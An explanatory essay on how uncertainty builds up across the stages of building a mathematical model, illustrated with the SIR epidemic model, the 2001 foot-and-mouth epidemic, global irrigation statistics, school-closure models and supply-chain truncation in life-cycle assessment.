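# How uncertainty builds up in the making of a model, and what its users need to be told

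## What a model is and where uncertainty enters it

A mathematical model represents part of the world in equations, so that people can work out things they cannot easily observe or try, such as how far a disease will spread, how high a river will rise or how households will respond to a tax. Modellers must choose what to measure, what to leave out, which equations to use and which numbers, or parameters, to put in them. In *Models and Numbers*, Kaiser, Buklijas and Gluckman (2021) claim that uncertainty builds up at each step, from collecting data, through choosing the scale, scope and boundaries, to selecting parameters. They also say that modellers have a moral duty to tell users about this uncertainty, above all when the users want a prediction.

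The claim arose from the epidemic models of 2020. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had little experimental evidence and relied on models instead. *Epidemiological models and COVID-19* (Iranzo and Pérez-González, 2021) describes a case from Imperial College London, the home of the simulation CovidSim. Modellers there raised one input, the share of hospital patients who would need intensive care, from 15 to 30 percent. The change had a large effect on predicted deaths and weighed heavily in the British decision to lock down on 23 March 2020. A minister who saw only the forecast could not have known how much it depended on that percentage.

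### Models and their purposes

The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) defines a model as a representation of some portion of the world in a form that people can readily manipulate. A mathematical model takes the form of equations. The portion of the world it represents is its target system.

Kaiser and colleagues use a longer formula, in which a scientist uses model M to represent system S for purpose P. It closely resembles one by the philosopher Ronald Giere, whose *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality* (2004) describes scientists as using models to represent aspects of the world for specific purposes. In *An agent-based conception of models and scientific representation* (2010), Giere adds that the scientists must intend the representation, because just about anything can stand for anything else. Equations alone do not determine what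 they represent. Researchers have used epidemic models for measles, computer viruses and rumours, according to *Survey on mathematical modeling of infectious disease dynamics* (Eshtewy, Forootani and Ahangari Sisi, 2026).

Since a model is defined partly by its purpose, Kaiser and colleagues judge it by its fitness for that purpose and decline to call it true or false. Modellers deliberately leave things out of every model, so a strict comparison with the target system would make all models false and would not help anyone choose between them. Fitness does distinguish between models, and it depends on the use. The National Research Council gives the example of a model that estimates the average stress in a machine part well but the maximum stress badly. That model is good enough for an engineer who needs the average but dangerous for one who needs the maximum.

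Fitness for purpose is one of several ways to think about a model's quality. Parker (2024), in *Model Evaluation*, also lists accurate and comprehensive representation and relevant similarity. Even when a model is judged by its fitness, its predictions, such as a peak in April, will still turn out true or false. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome research that fitness for purpose can fail as a test when the people who generate data are separate from the people who use them. Something similar can happen when a finished model passes to users whose purposes its makers did not have in mind. Those users cannot judge its fitness unless someone tells them what went into it.

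### The SIR model

One small model will serve as an example throughout. William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick introduced the SIR model in 1927, and it remains the simplest standard model of an epidemic. It divides a population of N people into three groups: S, the susceptible, who can catch the disease; I, the infected, who can pass it on; and R, the recovered or removed, who can do neither. (S here counts people and no longer stands for a system.) In the form that Prodanov (2020), in *Analytical Parameter Estimation of the SIR Epidemic Model*, uses, three equations give the rate at which each group changes:

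dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

In the first equation, the susceptible group shrinks by the number of new infections. Each infected person would infect β (beta, the infection rate) others per day if everyone were susceptible. Only a fraction S/N of people are susceptible, so the I infected people cause βSI/N new infections per day. In the second equation, the infected group gains these new cases and loses those who recover. A fraction γ (gamma, the recovery rate) of the infected recover each day, so the average infection lasts 1/γ days. The third equation adds the recoveries to R.

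When everyone is susceptible, a case infects an average of β people per day for 1/γ days, or β/γ people in all. This total is the basic reproduction number, R0. Eshtewy and colleagues draw their example curves with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1. If these rates are per day, infections last ten days and R0 is 3.

The second equation also shows when an epidemic peaks. Its right-hand side can be written as I(βS/N − γ), which is positive as long as S/N exceeds 1/R0. With an R0 of 3, the infected group therefore grows until only a third of the population is still susceptible. If the outbreak starts from a few cases and nobody is immune, the share of the population that has the infection at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0, which is about 30 percent for an R0 of 3.

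R0 depends on the population as well as the germ. Iranzo and Pérez-González express it as the product of the number of contacts an infected person has per day, the chance of transmission at each contact, and the number of days the infection lasts. If people halve their contacts, R0 halves too.

### The stages of construction

The SIR model is short enough for a reader to see every choice in it. The stages of its construction follow in order, each with one uncertain choice.

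1. Purpose. The modeller settles what the model is for. A hospital planner needs the height of the peak, while an official deciding whether to trace contacts needs to know whether the outbreak will grow at all.
2. Data collection. Somebody decides what to count. Prodanov fitted the model to deaths before turning to cases, because a lack of tests and the unspecific symptoms of COVID-19 made early case counts less trustworthy.
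3. Boundaries, scope and scale. The model treats the population as closed, with no arrivals or departures, although real cities are open. The modeller must also decide whether to treat a country as one population or as many.
4. Equations. In the SIR model people can infect others the moment they catch the disease. A rival, the SEIR model, adds a group of exposed people who have caught the disease and cannot yet pass it on.
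5. Parameters. Suppose β is 0.3 and the infection lasts just under seven days instead of ten (γ = 0.15). R0 falls from 3 to 2, and the share infected at the peak falls from 30 percent to 15.
6. Computer code. Prodanov proved that no formula in ordinary functions gives the number of infected people over time, so a computer has to approximate it. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, the equations multiply a small outbreak in a large population by about 400 in thirty days. A simple program that updates the numbers once a day multiplies it by about 240.
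7. Scenario. Before each run the modeller assumes outside conditions, for instance how far people will cut their contacts if schools close.

Modellers make such a chain of choices even when they know the governing laws well. The National Research Council gives the example of an analyst predicting how deep a fast aluminium rod will drive into an aluminium plate. The laws of conservation of mass, momentum and energy add very little uncertainty. But the analyst then assumes that metal under such pressure behaves like a fluid, picks an expression for its viscosity and chooses the grid on which the computer will solve the equations. The code gives a depth of about 0.7 centimetres. Each choice could have moved that figure away from the real depth, some much further than others. An epidemiologist has no comparably strong laws to start from, only the bookkeeping rule that S, I and R add up to N.

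This supports the factual part of the claim by Kaiser and colleagues and predates that claim by nine years. It also qualifies the phrase "builds up". Adding up the stages does not give the total uncertainty, because some uncertainties are independent, others move together, and good measurements can narrow them. The council also found that analysts usually carry the uncertainty of a model's inputs through to its output but give much less attention to other sources, so the range printed beside a result may cover only a few of the choices behind it.

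Modellers move back and forth between the numbered stages. In *Ten iterative steps in development and evaluation of environmental models*, Jakeman, Letcher and Norton (2006) keep every stage open to review and revision. In *Ecological models*, Hamilton, Powell and colleagues (2019), who worked on two models of an Australian wetland, likewise expect modellers to go back whenever new information arrives. An epidemiologist whose model fits the data poorly may reconsider the equations or the quality of the case counts. The published model is the last version, and users will not learn which alternatives its makers tried and dropped unless somebody wrote them down. For a related reason, Refsgaard, van der Sluijs and colleagues (2007), in *Uncertainty in the environmental modelling process*, object to assessing uncertainty only once, after the model is finished. They want the modeller, the water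 manager and the people affected to identify its main sources together at the start.

### Three dimensions of uncertainty

Knowing the stage at which an uncertainty enters does not tell a user how serious it is or whether more research would help. Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003) wrote the classification in *Defining Uncertainty* because analysts used different words for the same kinds of uncertainty and the same words for different kinds. They define uncertainty as any departure from the unattainable ideal of complete determinism, and describe it along three dimensions.

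Location is the place in the model where the uncertainty lies. Walker and colleagues distinguish five locations: the context (the boundaries and framing of the problem), the model itself (structure and computer code), the inputs, the parameters, and the outcome, where uncertainty from the other four accumulates. These locations match the stages above fairly well, though data collection has no separate heading. The Dutch environmental agency PBL adapted the scheme for its guidance and gave data and expert judgement their own locations.

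Level is how deep the uncertainty goes. The shallowest is statistical uncertainty, which probabilities can describe adequately, as with measurement error. With scenario uncertainty, people can list possible outcomes but have no sound basis for giving them probabilities. In recognised ignorance, they know that they do not understand the mechanisms, and even the scenarios have a weak basis. The deepest level is total ignorance, where people do not know what they do not know. Walker and colleagues illustrate the range with two journeys. Captain Cook could plan a voyage round the globe years ahead, whereas Lewis and Clark, crossing the unexplored American West, could expect forks in the road but not know where they would be. Most reported error ranges describe only statistical uncertainty, and they can be trusted only if the equations are reasonably good and the data resemble the situation in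 which people will use the model.

The third dimension, nature, separates lack of knowledge from variability. Research may reduce lack of knowledge, which the literature often calls epistemic uncertainty. Variability, also called aleatory or stochastic uncertainty, belongs to the target system itself. Because of variability, someone who tosses a fair coin cannot predict the next toss, even though they know that heads will come up half the time. If the coin may be bent, they also lack knowledge of how often heads will come up.

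Chance affects whether an epidemic takes off, even when the model's parameters are known exactly. Suppose that in the SIR model β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, and that infections and recoveries happen at random at those rates. A single infected arrival either recovers before infecting anyone, with probability 1/4, or infects someone first, with probability 3/4. Let q be the probability that the outbreak dies out early. After an infection there are two cases, and both of their chains of infection must die out, so q = 1/4 + (3/4)q². The solution that applies is q = 1/3. The SIR equations show certain growth for these values, but one in three such arrivals starts no epidemic. Further study of β and γ would not reduce this uncertainty.

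The two natures of uncertainty often occur together. Refsgaard and colleagues give the example of the hundred-year flood, which is the flood level a river reaches on average once a century. Longer records and better analysis improve the estimate of its size, but the weather would still be unpredictable. Walker and colleagues admit that the line between the two natures is partly a matter of judgement. They also warn that research can increase uncertainty by uncovering unsuspected complications.

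Two uncertainties in the SIR model illustrate the scheme. Suppose doctors estimate the average length of infection from the first forty patients. The uncertainty is located in a parameter, γ. Its level is statistical, because the doctors can put a range around their average, and its nature is mostly lack of knowledge, because more patients would narrow the range. But if those forty were all in hospital and sicker than most, the range would be too narrow to trust, and the level of uncertainty would be deeper than statistical.

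Now suppose the modeller needs to know how far people will reduce their contacts in a lockdown that has not yet begun. The uncertainty is located in an input, an outside force acting on β. In a new epidemic its level is scenario uncertainty, because the modeller can run the model for several reductions but cannot say how likely each one is. With an R0 of 3, halving contacts leaves each case infecting 1.5 others at first, and the epidemic grows. Cutting contacts by three quarters lowers the figure to 0.75, and the epidemic shrinks. Walker and colleagues count human behaviour among the sources of variability, although surveys of how people intend to act could reduce any part of the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge.

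## Uncertainty from data collection

Before a number enters a model, people define the quantity, choose where to look for it, measure it, correct the measurements and fill the gaps. Each step can add an error, and a modeller who receives only the finished number cannot see these errors.

### How people produce a number

Uncertainty can first arise from the definition of the quantity being measured. Hydrologists distinguish between the water farmers withdraw from a river and the water that reaches their fields. *Improvement of the Irrigation Scheme in the ORCHIDEE Land Surface Model*, a study of irrigation in China, puts the losses between the two at up to 61.6 percent of the water withdrawn in some regions. Anyone who mistakes one quantity for the other can make an error of that size, however carefully the water authority measured.

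Next, someone decides which cases to record, or records only those they can reach. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) examines Aquastat, the water database of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Aquastat's figures on the share of grain grown under irrigation cover 47 countries, about a quarter of the world's, with none in Europe or the Americas. The average of these figures describes the world only if the missing countries resemble those 47.

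Measurement is often indirect. In Britain's 2001 epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease, a viral infection of cattle, sheep and pigs, vets could not observe the day a farm became infected, so they estimated it from the age of the sores on the animals. Chis Ster and Ferguson (2007), in *Transmission Parameters of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic in Great Britain*, had to fit their model to those estimates.

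Corrections add errors too. To compare their model's irrigation with official figures for withdrawals, the ORCHIDEE modellers had to allow for water lost on the way, so they divided the model's figure by an efficiency factor. A factor of 0.5, for example, doubles the figure. If the true efficiency is 0.4, the figure should be multiplied by 2.5, so the result is 20 percent too low. Puy (2022) objects that the efficiency values in global models play down ambiguity and reduce a complicated reality to "easy-to-manage numbers".

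Finally, compilers fill gaps in the data. Aquastat's compilers, for example, may carry an old value forward or draw a straight line between two official figures. They filled in almost all of the values for irrigated grain and have carried them forward since 1995 without an update, so a plot of these values will show decades of stability that nobody observed.

For such reasons *Models and numbers* describes data as "partly constructions". Other people could have chosen different definitions, samples and corrections, and would have obtained different numbers. But these choices do not fully determine what people find. In 2001 officials could have counted a farm as infected on a vet's diagnosis, or only after a positive laboratory test. They accepted the vet's diagnosis and counted 2,026 infected farms, but they could not choose how many samples would test positive. *Accuracy of models for the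 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic* (Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues, 2008) reports that laboratory staff tested samples from 1,720 of these farms and confirmed infection in 1,320.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose that many people measure the same thing. Random error scatters their readings on both sides of the true value. Systematic error, or bias, pushes all the readings the same way. Averaging n independent readings shrinks the random part of the error and leaves the bias as it was:

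mean squared error = bias² + variance/n

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual readings scatter. The square root of the mean squared error is the typical error of their average, in the same units as the readings.

If a method has a bias of 5 and its readings have a standard deviation of 10, the average of 100 readings has a typical error of √(25 + 1), or about 5.1. Taking 10,000 readings lowers this only to √(25 + 0.01), or about 5.0, a reduction of 2 percent. An unbiased method with the same scatter would need only four readings to reach a typical error of 5, since √(100/4) = 5.

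The larger sample can even mislead readers by making them more confident in a wrong value. The usual 95 percent range around an average covers only random error, so here it narrows from about ±2 to ±0.2 while the average stays 5 units off.

How much a bias matters depends on what the data are used for. Suppose that tests find half of all infections throughout an outbreak. The case counts are then half as large as they should be, but they grow at the right rate, because halving every count leaves the ratio between one week and the next unchanged. An official can therefore use the counts to judge whether the outbreak is growing, but a planner who takes them as the number of people infected will get the wrong answer. If the share of infections that tests find changes from week to week, the growth rate is also wrong, and so is any forecast that relies on it.

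### How measurement error weakens a slope

Random error may cancel out in an average, but it produces a bias when a modeller estimates how one quantity depends on another. Suppose that y rises by 2 for every unit of x, that the true values of x have a variance of 4, and that whoever records x adds random errors with a variance of 1. The standard method of fitting a straight line divides the covariance of x and y, a measure of how far they vary together, by the variance of x. The errors have nothing to do with y, so the covariance stays at 2 × 4 = 8. The recorded values of x, however, have a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. The fitted slope is 8/5, or 1.6. In general:

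fitted slope = true slope × var(x)/(var(x) + error variance)

Errors have raised many of the highest recorded values of x, so the matching y values are lower than the recorded x would suggest. The reverse happens at the low end, and both effects flatten the line. Collecting more data of the same kind would bring the estimate closer to 1.6 without correcting this error. Random errors in y do less harm because they add scatter around the line but leave its slope right on average.

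Whether a slope of 1.6 is a mistake again depends on how the model is used. Somebody who wants to predict y from new, equally noisy readings of x should use 1.6. But if a policy raises x itself by one unit, y will rise by 2, and the model will understate the effect by a fifth.

Chis Ster and Ferguson tried something similar with their infection dates. They added random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two days, then refitted three models to ten data sets altered in this way. The average estimates stayed within the original 95 percent intervals, so they concluded that errors in the dates made little difference. Yet the estimated infectiousness of both cattle and sheep fell in all three models, by between 9 and 17 percent. The mathematics is more complicated than for a straight line, but errors that averaged zero again shifted the estimates in one direction. If the vets'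 dates already contained such errors, the original estimates were probably somewhat low too.

### The 70 percent figure for irrigation

Scientists and officials often write that irrigation accounts for 70 percent of the fresh water that people withdraw worldwide. Puy and colleagues collected 2,925 documents that give this figure or are cited for it, and traced the citations back. About 30 percent of the citation paths ended in a document that did not contain the figure, and another 30 percent ended in one that gave it with neither data nor a source. For this figure and a similar one about food production, only about 1.5 percent of the documents cited in support had original data. The oldest source with original data for the water figure, a 1992 report by the World Resources Institute, used national statistics from France, the United States and the Soviet Union, and only one document in the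 collection cites it.

Authors also changed the claim as they passed it on. Some turned "approximately 70%" into "70%", and others presented an upper or lower limit as the figure itself. In about 9 percent of the paths, a hedged statement became a flat one. Authors commonly reported withdrawals as consumption, or the reverse. The two differ because much of the water that farmers withdraw returns to rivers and aquifers, where others can use it, while consumed water is no longer available.

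The World Bank cites the 70 percent figure to argue that industry and households will need some of the water that farms now take. The developers of CLM4.5, a model of the land surface, used it as an input for calculating how moist irrigated soil should be. *Downscaled global 60-meter resolution estimates of irrigation water sources (2000–2015)*, a paper presenting a new data set, repeats the figure without qualification in its opening paragraph.

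*Models and numbers* attributes the success of science to the data and assumptions that scientists share. The history of the irrigation figure complicates this account, because thousands of authors shared the figure but most had copied it. Agreement on a number is evidence for it only when some of those who agree have checked it independently.

The 70 percent figure may still be roughly right. Aquastat, the source that authors cite most, supports it as an average weighted by each country's water use, but the plain average and the median across countries are both far from 70 percent. For their own calculation, Puy and colleagues took the lowest and highest available estimates of the water withdrawn for irrigation, industry and households in each of 140 countries. They drew values at random between these limits, added them up, and repeated the process many times.

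The paper's abstract gives the extremes of irrigation's simulated share, 45 and 90 percent, but the middle 95 percent of the simulations lay between 70 and 85 percent. The familiar figure is therefore at the low end of the likely range, and the belief that irrigation is the largest user of water is well supported.

Even the range of 70 to 85 percent is probably too narrow. The simulations drew each country's value separately, so a high draw for one country could offset a low draw for another. Real errors may not cancel this way, because the models behind the estimates all used the same map of irrigated areas, and an error in that map could bias many countries' estimates in the same direction. At least four other maps exist, and for a single grid cell the maps can differ by a factor of up to 100. The choice of equations for irrigation demand adds further uncertainty.

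### The dispute over the foot-and-mouth data

During the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, models were already in use while the data were in dispute. *Parallels, differences and lessons*, which compares the epidemic with COVID-19, recounts that modellers' projections informed culling on an unprecedented scale. The most disputed policy, the contiguous cull, required officials to have animals on farms next to an infected farm slaughtered within 48 hours of the diagnosis, even if those animals showed no signs of disease.

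Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor (2006), in *Use and abuse of mathematical models*, blamed "unvalidated predictive models" for the policy. Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues (2011), in *Destructive tension*, complained that the modellers had relied on data from dissimilar epidemics and on inaccurate figures for the farm population. They also objected to the biological assumptions behind the models' equations and parameters.

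The modellers' own papers confirm much of the complaint about the farm population. Tildesley and colleagues list 188,496 farms with livestock, of which only 142,496 took part in the census of June 2000. Chis Ster and Ferguson used a version of the same census with 134,986 farms. The animal counts dated from the summer before the epidemic, and births and sales had since changed the number of animals on farms. The records placed each farm at its farmhouse, although many farms consist of scattered pieces of land. The culling database often held several entries for one farm. Chis Ster and Ferguson could not tell whether these were typing errors or separate culls of cattle and sheep, so they used the last date.

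Even the number of animals killed is uncertain. The government told Parliament that it was about 6.5 million, but that the figure could rise slightly because officials had not always recorded very young animals accurately (Hansard, 2002). Kitching and colleagues put the deaths from the epidemic and its control at about ten million.

In testimony to a parliamentary enquiry, reproduced in *Wrong, but Useful*, Professor King answered the charge about dissimilar epidemics by saying that the models "were learning from the way this outbreak happened" and had picked up such things as incubation periods from its early stages. That answers the charge in part, but early data also have weaknesses. The model of Tildesley and colleagues uses the contacts that officials traced between farms to estimate how the risk of infection falls with distance. Chis Ster and Ferguson declined to use these contacts.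 Very few of those from early in the epidemic were still confirmed in the final database, and the contacts that officials could trace may not have been typical.

A second defence is to accept that the records had faults and examine how much they mattered. Tildesley and colleagues took a later version of one of the 2001 models, fitted it to regional totals and checked its predictions farm by farm. It gave the right final status for 92 percent of farms, but because most farms escaped the epidemic, a forecast that no farm would be infected or culled would have scored about 95 percent. The model identified only 12 percent of the farms that reported infection. However, two runs of the same model agreed on only 13.5 percent of infected farms. Most of the misses therefore reflect the chance course of an epidemic, which better records could not have helped to predict.

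*Disease Prevention versus Data Privacy* tested the farm records more directly. Simulated outbreaks in Cumbria infected an average of 1,012 farms with the recorded data and 1,040 when the researchers shuffled the farms between locations. Errors about which herd lives where hardly change the predicted size of an epidemic, though they would matter to an official deciding which farm to visit.

These results concern regional totals and errors that fall at random. A systematic error could have passed both tests, because the modellers took their comparisons from the same records. Vets could have missed infected sheep flocks, for example, but Mansley and colleagues report that blood tests after the epidemic found very few. False alarms are harder to rule out. The modellers counted 400 farms as infected even though samples from them failed to confirm the disease. A negative sample does not prove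 that a farm was free of the disease, so the number of false alarms is unknown. The critics were right that the data were poor, but the modellers showed that some of the faults did little harm to predictions of the epidemic's overall size.

### What should accompany the data

A modeller needs an estimate of the random error in a data set, a separate judgement of its likely bias, and a note of which errors the entries share. In the example of the weakened slope, a modeller who knows that the error variance is 1 can multiply the estimated slope of 1.6 by 5/4 to recover the true slope of 2. This correction cannot be worked out from the recorded values alone.

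The numbers should also come with their definitions, so that nobody mistakes water withdrawn for water consumed, or a vet's diagnosis for a laboratory result. They should come with their known gaps as well. Aquastat's compilers mark which values they estimated or filled in, but an author who copies "70%" into an introduction omits those marks. Chis Ster and Ferguson treated a gap more carefully. They stated their assumption that only farms with a diagnosis had spread the disease, then used their model to estimate that about 97 of the 7,457 other culled farms had been infected. Because the model was fitted under that same assumption, they warned that the number might rise in a fuller analysis.

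Records of corrections are especially easy to lose. Chis Ster and Ferguson's model predicted a high risk in Wales, where few farms had caught the disease. They cite a personal communication from Matt Keeling, who had led the work on one of the 2001 models, saying that his group had reduced the sheep numbers on Welsh farms by 30 percent and obtained a better match. The census may have overstated the number of sheep, or the model may have been wrong about Wales, and the better match does not show which. A later user who received only the reduced numbers could easily have taken them for the census count.

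## Uncertainty from system boundaries, scope and scale

Even with flawless data, a modeller would have to decide how much of the world to include in the model. Some quantities are inside the model, and its equations determine how they change. Others are outside inputs, which the modeller sets and the equations cannot alter. The modeller also chooses a grain, which is how finely the model divides space, time and population. In the SIR model, the three groups of people are inside, the cut in contacts during a lockdown is an outside input, and the grain is one undivided population. The model leaves out travellers and school lessons.

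### How the boundary can change the answer

According to *Models and numbers*, people tend to describe open systems, which exchange things with their surroundings, as if they were closed. If a region has 50 cases of a disease and each case infects 0.8 others, a closed model predicts 40 cases in the next generation, 32 in the one after that, and eventually none. If 10 people also arrive already infected in each generation, the next generation has 0.8 × 50 + 10 = 50 cases, and the outbreak stays at that level for as long as the arrivals continue. The disease and the residents' behaviour are the same in both calculations, so the results differ only because of where the system's boundary is drawn.

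The 10 arrivals are an outside input, fixed whatever happens in the region. But travellers also carry the disease out. Suppose each case infects 0.8 people at home and 0.3 in a neighbouring region, and the neighbour's cases do the same. Each case then infects 1.1 people in total. If the modeller puts both regions inside the boundary, the modelled outbreak grows by about 10 percent per generation.

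In *All models are wrong*, a lecture on modelling social and business systems, Sterman (2002) argues that almost nothing is truly an outside input. Even the weather responds to people. Sterman cites evidence that pollution on the eastern seaboard of the United States builds up during the working week, and that rain there is most likely at the weekend. In Sterman's view, side effects are ordinary effects that planners left outside the boundary of their thinking.

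No model can include everything, so modellers have to choose what to include based on the model's purpose. A hospital manager planning next week's beds can treat arrivals as fixed, but a minister considering closing the border needs a model that includes travel.

### Grain and even mixing

Changing a model's resolution is harder than averaging its inputs. Suppose two equally thick layers of rock have hydraulic conductivities (a measure of how easily water passes through) of 1 and 9. For water that flows along the layers, the pair has an overall conductivity of 5, the ordinary average. For water that has to cross both layers, the less conductive layer slows the flow, and the overall conductivity is 2/(1/1 + 1/9) = 1.8. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, point out that hydrologists typically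 measure such properties on a much smaller scale than the blocks in their models, which may be metres or kilometres across. The relation between the two scales is generally unknown.

A modeller can try to represent every scale that matters, but this takes a lot of computation and often adds parameters that nobody knows well. The National Research Council describes the usual alternative, which is to choose a cutoff scale and replace everything below it with a simplified formula. Modellers tune these formulas to problems with known answers, and the formulas can fail on others. For example, one that engineers use for shock waves works for flat waves in a single material but gives wrong results when several materials meet.

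The SIR model represents a population at the coarsest possible scale. Its term βSI/N assumes even mixing, so an infected person is equally likely to meet anyone, whether a grandchild at home or a stranger across the country. The model leaves out households, ages, jobs and distances.

If half the population instead has three times as many contacts as the other half, and people otherwise meet at random, an outbreak with the same R0 of 3 stops growing once 52 percent of people have caught the disease, rather than 67 percent under even mixing. By that point about 70 percent of the busy half and 33 percent of the quiet half have caught it. Busy people tend to catch the disease early, so those still susceptible have fewer contacts on average.

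Silva, Del Valle and Plank (2025) likewise write in *Ethical considerations in infectious disease modelling for public health policy* that assuming even mixing often leads to overestimates of transmission. It can also lead to underestimates. Busy people are more likely both to catch the disease and to pass it on, which in this example makes R0 1.25 times as high as the average number of contacts would suggest. A modeller who used only the average would get an R0 of 2.4 instead of 3 and expect the epidemic to start too slowly. In either case, a model with one group cannot show that the disease affects the busy half twice as much.

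### The harms that school-closure models leave out

Nearly every country closed its schools during the COVID-19 pandemic; Silva and colleagues name Burundi, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan as the exceptions. Governments relied mainly on earlier influenza research and on new models of how closures would slow the virus. Some modellers also estimated economic costs, but epidemic models typically left out lost learning, mental distress, missed school meals and the strain on parents without childcare. These harms often fell hardest on poor families, single parents and disabled pupils. If a model's boundary includes infections but excludes lost learning and similar harms, a longer closure will nearly always look better, because the output includes the benefits and few of the harms.

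A boundary can also distort the quantity the model is supposed to predict. Silva and colleagues ask whether children at home might spend more time with their grandparents and infect them. Researchers cannot answer that question with a model that leaves out those meetings.

The period a model covers is also a boundary. Suppose that 1,000 people would catch a disease within 100 days if schools stayed open. Closing schools cuts this to 400, but the other 600 catch it in the following months. A modeller who stops at day 100 will report 600 infections prevented, when they were only delayed. To guard against this, Silva and colleagues suggest trying longer periods, modelling what happens after schools reopen, and reporting how many people are still susceptible at the end. The delay may still be useful, for instance if a vaccine is coming.

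Value judgements shape these choices early, often from the moment the question is posed. A government that asks whether to close schools or keep them open has already ruled out staggering attendance, or closing bars and restaurants instead. Choosing which output to measure also involves values. For example, one policy might prevent ten deaths among people with eight years left to live, while another prevents four among people with forty years left. The first saves more lives, but the second saves more years of life (160 compared with 80).

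Silva and colleagues identify harms that modellers left out, but they ran no model of their own and do not show how large these harms were compared with the illness and death that closures prevented. They also accept that some harms may never fit into the equations, since it is unclear how to weigh lost schooling against mortality. In such cases they want teachers, parents and social scientists to describe the harms alongside the model's output.

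### Where to cut a supply chain

Analysts have tried to measure what a boundary leaves out in life-cycle assessment, which adds up the resources a product uses and the pollution it causes. A bottling firm, for example, buys glass, the glassmaker buys gas, and the gas company buys pipes. An analyst who follows these chains supplier by supplier has to stop somewhere, and the total leaves out everything beyond that point. Analysts call this shortfall the truncation error.

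Input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, can be used to estimate the energy used across a product's whole supply chain. Suppose making a dollar's worth of any product takes one unit of energy directly, plus 50 cents of purchases from other firms. The total energy per dollar is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 units. An analyst who counts only the factory's own energy use finds half of this total, and one who also counts the direct suppliers' use finds three quarters. The imported cases add up in the same way. The 10 arrivals infect 8 people, who infect 6.4 more on average, and so on, for a total of 50 cases.

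*Errors in Conventional and Input-Output-based Life-Cycle Inventories* (Lenzen, 2000) reports that the error from cutting off a supply chain varies with the product and can be around 50 percent. Lenzen's related chapter on Australian data, in *Uncertainty in IO-based LCI*, gives more detail. An analyst who followed about 10,000 chains, two steps up from the factory, would usually capture only 50 to 80 percent of the energy. For electricity generation, 100 suppliers were enough. Because the error differs between products, an analyst who compares a plastic bottle with a glass one may get the wrong answer even after cutting both chains at the same step.

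The tables have their own errors. For example, they treat all firms in an industry as alike, and imports as if domestic firms had made them. Lenzen estimates that most single entries are uncertain by 20 to 80 percent but energy totals by only 10 to 20 percent, because random errors partly cancel in a sum. Truncation errors do not cancel because they always lower the total, so they act like bias in a set of measurements.

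Later work makes the size of the truncation error less certain. When researchers used a table of the world economy to fill gaps in the life-cycle database Ecoinvent, the calculated contribution to global warming rose by a median of 7 percent and an average of 14 percent. They had corrected only the gaps that were easy to identify, and expected further work to raise the figures. Ward, Wenz and colleagues (2018), in *Truncation Error Estimates in Process Life Cycle Assessment Using Input-Output Analysis*, found that the estimates depend heavily on how analysts make them, and that stricter rules about where to cut off the supply chain help little. Nobody has observed a complete supply chain, so most estimates compare a truncated system with an artificial complete one. Lenzen's 50 percent is thus a difference between two models. It is good evidence that truncation can matter, but an analyst should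 not use it to correct a particular product's total.

Practical limits often determine where modellers draw a system's boundaries. Agez et al. (2020) note that boundaries in life-cycle studies largely depend on the available data and research resources, which makes the studies hard to compare.

### Can anyone verify a model of an open system?

Verifying a model, in the strict sense, means showing that it is true. Oreskes and colleagues argue that nobody can do this for a model of a natural system, because natural systems are always open. They use "open" broadly, to cover outside influences, poorly known parameters, detail too fine for the chosen resolution, and assumptions built into the measurements.

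Oreskes and colleagues give the example of a person who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but a visitor finds the house empty because the person's mother has died. The promise was sincere but incomplete, and the visitor cannot tell this from the empty house. Finding the person at home and writing would not prove that it is raining either. To conclude that it is would be the mistake of affirming the consequent, which Oreskes and colleagues say modellers make when they call a model verified because its output matches the data.

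More than one model can match the same data. In the region with a steady 50 cases, an open model with 0.8 infections per case and 10 arrivals fits the data, and so does a closed model in which each case infects exactly one other. More case counts will not separate the two, because their predictions differ only when something changes. If residents halve their contacts, the closed model predicts that the outbreak will die out, while the open model predicts that it will settle at 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 cases. If officials stop all arrivals, the closed model predicts no change, while the open model predicts that the outbreak will end.

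Oreskes and colleagues argue that a match between model and data only partly confirms the model. It makes the model more probable, especially if the observations are many and varied. They cite a review of five hydrological models whose predictions researchers later compared with events. None of the models had predicted accurately. Such failures typically arise because the modellers misunderstood the system or did not foresee a change in outside conditions, such as the climate. They conclude that models are mainly useful for guiding further research.

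Many modellers reply that fitness for purpose is enough. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, defines validation as showing that a model meets stated performance requirements for its intended use. The result holds only for the stated context, so the modeller must validate again if that context changes. Parker argued in 2020 that even the phrase "confirming a model" is misleading, because users who see a good match may trust other results that it does not support. Parker would test a narrower claim, for instance that US hurricane forecasters who use a certain model in a certain way, in a climate like today's, will very probably predict whether the sea will pass a danger level. People can check that claim against a sample of forecasts. The National Research Council likewise considers validation feasible for complex systems if modellers define the use, the conditions and the quantity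 of interest. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists judged models in this way, giving some less weight, or none, in estimates of future warming but not in estimates of some other variables.

The reply succeeds where people can test a model in conditions like those in which they will use it. The closed model of the region is adequate for forecasting next month's cases while travel and contacts stay the same. Even a hundred correct forecasts of that kind would be no evidence about the effect of closing the border. Parker accepts that direct tests are often impossible, as with a leak from a nuclear reactor, and that a model's success in one setting may be only weak evidence that it will work in another.

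How much confidence we can place in a model that passes a test depends on how strict the test is. *Testing and validating environmental models* criticises vague claims of "acceptable" agreement and asks for strict tests that invalid models are unlikely to pass. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate models are valid, and that a test passes all 10 but also a tenth of the invalid ones. Then 9 of the 19 models that pass, almost half, are invalid.

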